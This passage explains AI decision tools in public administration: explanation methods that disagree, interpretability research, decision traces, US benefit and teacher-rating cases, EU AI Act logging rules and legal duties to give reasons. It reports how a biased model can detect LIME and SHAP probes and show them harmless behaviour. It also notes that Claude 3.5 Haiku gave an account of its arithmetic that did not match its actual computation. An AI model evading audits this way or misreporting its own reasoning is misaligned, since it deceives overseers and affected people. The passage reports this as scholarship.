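In the benefit example, LIME, which estimates the effect of small changes, gives the largest coefficient to prescriptions. Shapley values, which explain the difference from a reference group, can give the largest contribution to any of the three features. A counterfactual, which describes a change that would cross the threshold, may mention only hospital nights. None of these results is mistaken, because each method describes something different. But people who use such tools usually want to know "the" important factors, and they see the differences as contradictions.

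In 2022, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies to find out how common that conflict was. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

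The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that the features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both use the network's gradients, had a correlation of only 0.001 on individual pixels.

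In an online study, the same team showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods disagree less about it. This would reduce some of the confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

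### What feature scores cannot reveal

Users often look at a feature's score to guess what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues found that for flexible models, one such score, the Shapley value, may contain no information about that.

For example, suppose that only hospital nights matter and that every family in the reference group had 12 of them. If two networks both give the refused child a score of −0.8 and the reference families −0.24, the Shapley value of hospital nights is −0.56 in both. But between 5 and 8 nights, the score could rise with each extra night in one network and fall in the other. The Shapley value doesn't reflect this difference because it only compares the child's score with the score at 12 nights.

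The theorem generalises this to every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and to any family of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. It applies when a user tests a yes-or-no question about the model, such as "does the output rise with this feature?". *Sensitivity* is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the truth is yes, and *specificity* is the guaranteed rate when it is no. For any test that relies only on the feature's score, the two rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss, where each rate is 0.5.

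This result concerns guarantees across all possible models, so the methods might work better on real networks. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of several datasets and checked whether the scores showed in which direction a feature should change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better on tables of data, but not on images. The theorem does not apply to linear models, so the contributions for the benefit score can be trusted once the reference group is known. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate failure for some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring such features together.

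Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. A caseworker who wants to know how extra hospital nights would change the result can enter 6, 7 and 8 nights and compare the outputs. This method is less elegant than a table of contributions, but it answers the caseworker's question.

### When the explainer has something to lose

So far, the person choosing the method has been trying to learn something. Bordt and colleagues call such situations *cooperative*, and give debugging and scientific research as examples. In an *adversarial* situation, the two sides want different things, as when a bank explains a rejected loan to a customer who may contest it. The bank then has an incentive to choose the explanation that is hardest to attack, and because post hoc methods are ambiguous, it has many to choose from.

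The table of Shapley values shows how easy this would be. A municipality that expected trouble over hospital records could use the second reference group and cite school absence in its letter to the family. Every number in the letter would be right, and the family could not tell that another choice had been available. Outright deception is also possible. Patel recounts work by Slack and colleagues showing that LIME and SHAP can be made to produce harmless-looking explanations of a biased model. Both methods create artificial cases, which software can recognise and process with an unbiased model, while real applicants go through the biased one.

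Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to leave such discretion to the operator should forbid black-box models. That goes further than the reference-group problem requires, because a regulator could fix the method, its settings and the reference group before the first claim arrives. But fixing them would not show that they were the right choices, and it would not protect against a disguised model. Their alternative, testing the decisions directly, protects better against such a model, provided the software cannot tell the test claims from real ones.

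### Newer tests of the older methods

Patel studied the effect of recording a person's age in different ways. Patel trained a model to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, froze it, and then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age bands. Drawing the bands in two ways gave six versions, each tested on the same 120 people. Patel also re-ran both methods with nothing changed to see how much the scores moved by chance.

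The predicted class changed for only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people. Yet depending on the version, 45 to 94 per cent had an unchanged prediction but a large change in the SHAP score for age, meaning a change larger than 95 per cent of those caused by re-running alone. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP between runs, and in four of the six versions the age bands changed its scores no more than re-running did. Some change in the scores is legitimate, because the banding changes what the model receives. The three most important features typically stayed the same, so for one model and one altered feature, at least, the ranking was much more reliable than the scores.

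*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that several popular methods of explaining AI can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the standard statistics of the time didn't correct for the number of comparisons. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence by itself of how a network works. Researchers should check that their method finds more in a trained network than in a random one, and this includes methods that analyze the network's internal workings.

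### Reading the network itself

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a network's calculations from its parts. An obvious starting point is the *neuron*, a unit that combines many incoming numbers into one, its activation, but for years this approach seemed unworkable. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, called neurons an unnatural unit for human understanding because many of them respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. In an early image model, Inception v1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers suspected that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. To separate these concepts, they trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

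*Circuit tracing* builds on this. Researchers replace part of the network with readable features, run one prompt, and draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the output. They then test the graph by suppressing or inserting features in the original model. The best-known results are in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the output to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. When the model wrote rhyming poems, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the line. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit, but it wrote that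 it had carried the one.

This comes much closer to a causal explanation than a table of feature scores does, because the researchers intervened on the steps themselves. The explanation was still partial, since the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried and described a substitute that only approximates the original model.

In 2026, several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's activity about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons. If neurons are readable, researchers can study the model itself rather than a trained approximation of it.

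In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata suggests that most neurons that look incoherent started by detecting one thing and came to detect others connected to it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

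Two studies in November gave the hypothesis firmer support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

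Scale remains a serious obstacle. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the part of the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so relatively few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to process a single token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A circuit for one specific question may be far smaller, but somebody has to find it and show that the rest can be ignored.

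Other researchers were sceptical of the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the top models work. Hilton's figure may be compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because one can know what activates most of a network's neurons without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

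In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but now gives priority to research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Neurons are already of some use for this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models, though neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

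Large models have therefore become more explainable to specialists who have the weights, good tools and a specific question. If a municipality used an open language model to read caseworkers' notes, such a specialist might find neurons that respond to school refusal, switch them off, and see whether the recommendation changed. The result would be evidence about what produced the output, but nobody can yet fully explain how a model of that size weighs the notes. The parent would also have to rely on the specialist's summary.

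## Tracing the steps an algorithm took

A *trace* is a record of the inputs, versions and steps a system used to reach a particular output. It can show whether a refusal came from the model's weights or from a blank field in a hospital register, though it doesn't make the model easier to understand. American courts have heard several cases in which people who lost benefits or feared for their jobs could not check the calculation.

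### What a trace must contain

A trace is good enough if someone else can use it to rerun the decision and get the same result. For the refused family in the Danish example, it might look like this:

| What to record | This family's claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | 5 hospital nights (hospital register), 1 long-term prescription (medicine database), 10 school days missed (school), with the date of each look-up |
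| Model version | The file with the starting value −2.0 and the weights 0.08, 0.5 and 0.03 |
| Settings | Count the past twelve months; treat a blank field as 0 |
| Threshold | 0.5 |
| Output | Score −0.8, probability 0.31, refusal |
| Human edits | A caseworker changed the school days from 12 to 10; nobody read the letter before it went out |

The model version matters because municipalities retrain their models. If a newer version gives each hospital night a weight of 0.05, the same family gets a probability of 0.28, and nobody can reproduce the 0.31 in its file.

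The setting for blank fields can decide a case. If the hospital register had failed to respond for the earlier child with 15 hospital nights, whose claim only just passed, the software would have treated the blank as 0. The probability would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.23, and the municipality would have refused the claim. A caseworker who read "hospital nights: 0" in the log could not tell this child from one who was never admitted, whereas the entry "no response, treated as 0" would show that the hospital data was missing.

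In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three things people can know about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, *structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and *run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in one run, with particular hardware and data. A trace provides run transparency, which people can have without the other two.

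Creel's examples show why examining the algorithm, the code or the record of a run is not enough on its own. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics, and someone who studied only the algorithm and the code would never find the error. Cosmologists discovered coding errors in standard software only when they ran the same model in two packages and compared the results, because a record of one run in one package would have looked normal.

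### Complete but unreadable

Anyone can read the trace of the benefit score in a minute, but a language model's trace is far too long to read. To produce one token, a model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 140 billion operations. Engineers could in principle log them all. At 50 lines to a page, the log would fill 2.8 billion pages for each token, and a refusal letter has several hundred tokens. Even if every line were correct, the reader would still not know why the model recommended a refusal.

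Creel makes the same point about software in general. A reader can always trace a program's path but may still not understand how the steps work together or how much each one contributed. For much the same reason, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a list of all the steps is not an adequate explanation for the affected person.

A model can also be readable without a record of the steps it took. If the municipality publishes its three-weight formula but doesn't keep the figures it entered for a claim, the parent can fully understand the model but can't find out how the municipality calculated the result.

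Nobody needs to store 140 billion operations, because the weights, the input and the settings are enough to regenerate them if the run is repeatable. Language model runs are often not repeatable.

Some of the variation in a language model's output is deliberate. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

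Even then the text can vary, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other users' requests are being handled at the same time. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the rest of the text then depends on that token.

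Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in 2025. They asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the team rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 responses were the same, though the model ran more slowly. Anyone who controls the server can therefore remove this source of variation.

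A municipality that rents a model usually doesn't control the server. The supplier may update or withdraw the model, and documents that the software looked up may have changed since. The municipality should therefore store the model's complete input, including any instructions the software added, and its complete output. That record proves what the model wrote even if nobody can reproduce it. The municipality shouldn't treat the model's description of its own reasoning as a trace of the calculation, because that description can be wrong, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the one.

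### The rules MYCIN could list

MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could ask why a piece of information was needed or how the program had reached a conclusion, and it would list the relevant rules. This trace was readable and matched the steps the program had taken, a combination that most modern systems cannot offer.

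William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the rules alone were not enough. In a 1983 paper, Clancey cited a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is sound because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently, but this reason was not in the program. Doctors who know the reason can tell when to break the rule, for example when a child's life depends on the drug.

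Another rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism. Its writers had added the age check so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but in the trace it looked like part of the medical basis for the conclusion.

William Swartout described a similar gap in 1983, in a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The program could describe its steps in English but could not explain why it lowered the dose for patients with high calcium. Its programmers knew that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely in patients on the drug, but they had coded only the resulting instruction. Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, started with a written set of medical facts and principles. A second program generated the dosing program from these and recorded how it did so, which allowed the system to cite the facts behind each step.

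This solution works when somebody knew the reason to begin with. In the Danish example, the weight of 0.5 for prescriptions came from training and nobody chose it, so a record of its origin would lead back to a file of old decisions, not to a principle that a caseworker could defend.

### Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help severely disabled people at home. For about 17 years, state nurses used their judgement to set each person's hours. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, as the Supreme Court of Arkansas recounts in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The algorithm used a 286-question assessment to sort people into 23 tiers, each with a set number of hours, and nurses could not move anyone to another tier. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. By May 2016, the change had cut hours for 47 per cent of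 recipients and raised them for 43 per cent.

Ethel Jacobs, who was about 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, had her Medicaid hours cut from 46 to 35 (Davis, *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*). The case went to trial in federal court in October 2016. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes from the transcript how her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, to work through her case by hand. The check revealed a mistake, which the state's lawyer then admitted. According to The Markup (2020), the litigation also revealed that the company implementing the algorithm had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

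In Creel's terms, Fries knew the algorithm, but the code did something else. The state had not noticed, and a recipient could hardly have noticed from a letter stating the new number of hours. Following one person's answers through the calculation exposed the mistake.

The evidence about diabetes was less clear. Fries later said that leaving it out was not an error, because a version of the algorithm that New York also used did not include it. A trace can show which version Arkansas ran, but not which one it should have chosen.

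De Liban also compared the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people. One man was recorded as having no foot problems because he was an amputee. Someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia received the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone. In the second case, the program sorted people as its rules prescribed, so the result was not a coding error. De Liban could call it absurd only because he knew something about the care such people need.

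The errors did not decide the court cases. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), Jacobs won on her claims about inadequate notice and lost on her claims that the state lacked ascertainable standards. The state could not cut her hours until it sent a notice that adequately explained why. Calo and Citron describe this as an injunction against automating home-care decisions, but the judgment mentions relief only for Jacobs, and the judge had earlier declined to block the assessment tool, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*.

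Seven other recipients, including Ledgerwood, sued in state court because the official notice of the new rule had not mentioned the algorithm. They won a temporary order, which the state's supreme court upheld. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the trial court ruled in May 2018 that the state could not use the method for anyone until it had adopted it properly. The supreme court noted in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) that the state then adopted a new rule and the trial court lifted the ban. A state could therefore have complied with the rulemaking judgment without fixing any of the coding errors.

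Similar problems have come up in Nebraska. *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (KFF Health News, 2026) reports that a tool from InterRAI, the organisation behind the Arkansas algorithm, has cut funding for almost 900 people there, and that Ohio and Indiana are introducing it. Critics say they have found seven errors in Nebraska's calculations, including typos that officials made when copying InterRAI's table of scores. They say such errors could give one person nearly $68,000 too much and another the same amount too little, News From The States reports. Anyone with the original table and the state's version can find copying errors like these by comparing the two.

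### Houston

Houston's teachers had no such opportunity. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated many of them partly with software from SAS, which compared their students' test score growth with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. These facts come from *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017).

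SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. A small error could change a teacher's rating, because an index of −2.01 fell into the lowest category and −1.99 did not.

The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them. It told teachers that changing one person's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's results. A trace of one teacher's score would therefore have to include the test results of all the students in the comparison. Giving those results to every teacher with a complaint would raise privacy problems, so an independent checker might be more practical.

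The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not test the urine samples, which no longer existed, and a general description of the laboratory's methods was not an adequate substitute. The court thought the teachers were in the same position and refused to throw out their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. It did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. It said that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

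The district settled the case in October 2017, before a final judgment, and paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017). It agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' side.

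The teachers lost their other main argument, that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. In a footnote, the court distinguished this from accuracy, by which it meant only that working software had calculated the score correctly from the right data. The law on rationality is very lenient and lets governments use "blunt tools", and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. A complete trace could have shown whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether growth in test scores is a good measure of a teacher.

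### Which faults show up

A trace is most helpful when it can be compared with something definite. Checking the inputs against the original records exposes wrong data, and checking the output against the published method exposes coding errors.

A list of inputs can also address some common suspicions about a decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that people have grounds for suspicion if the decision-maker had access to forbidden information, such as race, or ignored something essential, as when a lender never looks at an applicant's credit report. The list easily shows whether essential information was left out, but it only partly settles whether forbidden information was available, because a postcode can stand in for race when race isn't listed.

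If the system logs who reviewed each decision, the log also shows where human checks were skipped. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that accused between 34,000 and 50,000 people of fraud in two years, and Calo and Citron report that the agency made no effort to check its findings. A log would have shown an empty field for the reviewer's name. A completed field is weaker evidence that a check took place, since the named person may not have read the file.

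MiDAS also had a fault that a trace would have recorded without showing that it was a fault. The system spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. If someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the remaining eight, MiDAS would divide $6,500 by 13 and conclude that the person had earned $500 every week. It would then treat the difference between that figure and the reports of no income as fraud. The earnings and the arithmetic are correct, but it takes someone who knows how people lose jobs to see that the assumption of even earnings is wrong. When the agency later reviewed its fraud cases, it reversed 64 per cent of them.

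Colorado's benefits software denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which violated Colorado law. A trace of one of these denials would show a real conviction, the software's rule and the correct result of applying that rule. A programmer checking the trace for bugs would find none, but a lawyer who saw the rule might notice at once that it was illegal.

Other faults arise earlier, when people build the model. It may have learned from a poor proxy, as the Danish tool did from past grants. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, give the example of models meant to predict crime, which learn from arrests even though arrest rates differ greatly by race and neighbourhood. In Idaho, a court found that more than 18 per cent of the records behind a tool for setting disabled people's care budgets contained incomplete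 or unbelievable information. The trace of a single decision starts with the finished model, so it includes neither the old records nor the choice of target. Agencies can and should document training as well, but only a reader who already doubts that arrests are a good measure of crime will see a problem in a document that lists arrests as the target.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

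A trace held by the municipality does not rule out that the municipality used a threshold of 0.5 for most families and 0.6 for some, or changed the log after a complaint. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a solution in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that works even if the formula stays secret.

Before the first claim arrives, the municipality runs the file containing its formula and threshold, together with a long random number, through a one-way function and publishes the short code that comes out. This is a *cryptographic commitment*. Nobody can work out the formula from the code, and the municipality can't swap in a different formula later, because its code wouldn't match the published one.

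For each claim, the municipality also commits to the family's data and the result, and supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone check that the sealed formula, applied to the sealed data, gives that result, without revealing the formula. The family can open the envelope with its own data and check whether 5 hospital nights were recorded. If the municipality had secretly applied a threshold of 0.6 to a family with a probability of 0.55, it could not produce a valid proof of the refusal. A court could still order it to open the envelope with the formula. For decisions that involve chance, such as a visa lottery, officials also have to fix the source of the random numbers in advance, so that they can't repeat the draw until the people they favor win.

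Kroll and colleagues call this guarantee *procedural regularity*. It would have met part of the Houston teachers' complaint, because SAS could have kept its code secret and still proved that it had scored everyone with the same program. But a program used for everyone can still contain a mistake. If Arkansas had sealed its software in 2016, every proof would have been valid, and people with cerebral palsy would still have lost care hours.

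### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation.

The Act is much less specific than the table for the Danish family. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for benefits software, so a supplier could plausibly comply without recording how the software treats a blank field. Article 12 also gives the affected person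 no right to see the logs.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Suppliers and users must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a dispute over benefits. Arkansas reassessed Ethel Jacobs in February 2016, and the mistake in her case emerged at the trial in October, eight months later.

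## What a duty to give reasons requires

The municipality would have to give the Danish parent its reasons even if it provided a complete trace of how it reached its refusal. A legal reason is a statement that ties the facts an authority has found to a legal criterion, and so to the outcome. In the Danish school-refusal case, the fact was a doctor's forecast that the child's anxiety would last six to twelve months, and the criterion was that the illness had to be long-term. The forecast and the criterion support a refusal only once somebody judges that six to twelve months is too short to count as long-term.

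### How a reason commits the authority that gives it

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), points out that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because of high cholesterol accepts a reason to prescribe it to similar patients, although other reasons may outweigh it. Similarly, a municipality that says an illness forecast to last six to twelve months is too short commits itself to saying the same about the next child with that forecast, unless it can point to a relevant difference. It does not commit itself to paying for a child whose illness will last two years, because that claim could fail to meet another requirement.

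Schauer compares this commitment to a promise, since other people reasonably rely on it. The argument is about courts, whose reasons guide later cases. A caseworker's letter sets no such precedent, and families can seldom hold a municipality to what it told someone else. Ankestyrelsen's *At skrive en afgørelse* (2020), a handbook for caseworkers, includes a sample reply to a citizen whose neighbours received the help he or she wants. In it, the municipality says that confidentiality prevents it from discussing their cases. An appeals board that reads many letters is better placed to notice when a municipality applies a reason to one family but not to another. Sivilombudet (2023), Norway's parliamentary ombudsman, counts equal treatment and guidance for later cases among the benefits of good reasons.

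Giving reasons takes time, which is why trial judges rule on many objections with a single word. It also reduces the decision-maker's freedom in later cases, so an authority that is unsure about future claims has an incentive to state its reasons as narrowly as it can.

### Where the law imposes the duty

Some legal systems have a general statute on reasons, while others rely on scattered statutes and court rulings.

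| Legal system | When authorities must give reasons | What they must state |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | For all legal acts | The reasoning, clearly enough for the people affected and the court to follow |
| Denmark | For written decisions, unless the person gets everything requested | The legal rules, the main considerations behind any discretion and, where necessary, the key facts |
| Germany | For written and electronic decisions, with exceptions | The essential facts and legal grounds, and the considerations behind any discretion |
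| France | For listed kinds of unfavourable decision | The considerations of law and fact behind the decision |
| United Kingdom | No general duty, but many statutes and some court rulings require reasons | Conclusions on the main disputed issues, and how the authority reached them |
| United States (federal) | When agencies deny written requests or make rules | Brief grounds and, if a court reviews the decision, a rational connection between facts and outcome |
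| Canada | No general duty, but statute or fairness may require reasons | Coherent reasoning that responds to the person's main arguments |

The EU duty to give reasons comes from Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2012) makes it part of a person's right to good administration. Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, so it does not apply directly to a Danish municipality. The Court of Justice does not expect the reasons to cover every relevant fact and point of law.

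The Danish rules are in sections 22 to 24 of the Public Administration Act. Justitsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse af forvaltningsloven* (2012) gives someone who receives a decision orally 14 days to ask for written reasons. An authority may limit what it discloses if other interests, such as another person's privacy, clearly outweigh the recipient's interest in knowing.

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets authorities omit reasons when they issue many similar decisions or use automatic equipment, unless the individual case calls for reasons. A refusal that depends on how an illness affects one child's daily life would probably call for them. In France, an authority refusing the parent's claim would have to give reasons because everyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the benefit. If the authority refuses by not answering, the applicant can ask for the reasons afterwards.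 People affected by automated decisions have separate rights in addition to these general rules.

British courts have never recognised a general duty to give reasons. The House of Lords said so in *Doody* (1993), but still held that the home secretary had to tell prisoners serving life sentences why he had departed from the minimum term that the judges recommended. The usual test of adequacy comes from *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), in which the House of Lords accepted a planning inspector's reasons for letting a Romany woman in poor health keep her mobile home on protected land. Reasons can be brief, but they must be intelligible and deal with the "principal important controversial issues". Anyone challenging a decision must also show that the gap in the reasons caused them real prejudice.

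Councillors in Dover failed the same test when they approved more than 500 homes in a protected landscape, although their planning officers had recommended a smaller scheme to limit the damage. In 2017 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that quashed the permission, because the councillors had not properly explained why they rejected that advice.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency that denies a written request to give only "a brief statement of the grounds," and no statement if the denial is self-explanatory. Courts have required much more. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court considered the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had concluded that drivers would detach the belts. The Court found the decision arbitrary because the officials had not explained why they had not required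 airbags instead.

Canadian law on reasons has become stricter. Lang (2021), in *Reviewing Algorithmic Decision Making in Administrative Law*, traces the duty to *Baker* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, for example when a decision matters greatly to the person or a statute gives a right of appeal. In *Newfoundland Nurses* (2011), the same court held that even poor reasons satisfied the duty of fairness.

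*Vavilov* (2019) set a stricter standard for reasons. An official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, relying on an exception for the children of foreign governments' employees. The official had not addressed strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity, and the man won. The Court held that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must actually have justified the decision, not merely reached one that could be justified. The reasons must also reflect how much the person stands to lose.

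None of these systems requires a full account of the decision-maker's thinking. How much detail they require depends mostly on what was in dispute and how much judgement the decision involved. If the Danish child had turned 18, one sentence giving the date of birth and the age limit would be enough. Applying the word "serious" requires much more judgement from the caseworker, so a refusal on that ground needs more explanation.

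### What reasons are for

According to *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on automation and EU law, the EU duty is meant to let people challenge decisions and let courts review them. These aims overlap, but people need reasons earlier than courts do. The Danish parent normally has four weeks to appeal. If the municipality thinks the illness will pass too soon, the parent should ask the doctor for a new forecast. If it thinks the illness is too mild, a diary of the child's ordinary days would help more. Without reasons, the parent has to guess which condition to argue or argue them all. Reasons can also persuade people not to appeal, and Sivilombudet expects good ones to reduce complaints.

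A reviewing body needs to see which criterion the authority applied. If the municipality wrote that the child had not spent enough nights in hospital, Ankestyrelsen could see that the caseworker had counted hospital nights instead of assessing the effect on daily life, which is the legal criterion.

The *Baker* case shows how much a reviewer can learn from reasons. Mavis Baker had overstayed her visa in Canada and asked to apply for permanent residence without leaving. The refusal letter gave no reasons, but her lawyer obtained an immigration officer's notes, which dwelt on her mental illness, her many children and the likely cost to the welfare system. The Supreme Court treated the notes as the reasons for the decision and found that they gave a reasonable impression of bias, which nobody could have detected from the letter.

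The duty may also improve decisions before anyone challenges them. Borgerrådgiveren (2016), Copenhagen's citizens' adviser, says the duty is meant to better ensure that decisions are correct and rest on relevant and sufficient grounds. A caseworker who has to complete the sentence "the illness is not serious because" may find no reason in the file. Schauer notes that judges similarly talk about judgments that "will not write". The effect has limits, since the municipalities that made the flawed decisions in Ankestyrelsen's review were already under this duty, but nobody knows how many flaws there would have been without it.

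A fourth purpose is to respect the person's agency. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) argue that giving adequate reasons is an important part of doing so. On this view, a municipality that gives reasons treats the parent as someone who can understand and answer them, and it should do so even if the refusal is right and no appeal is possible. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that other benefits, such as more accurate predictions, can outweigh this consideration.

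The purposes can also conflict. A letter full of section numbers may satisfy a judge even though the parent cannot follow it. Ankestyrelsen advises caseworkers to put the assessment and the facts first, then the legal requirements, because citizens find the law hardest to understand.

### An adequate refusal and an inadequate one

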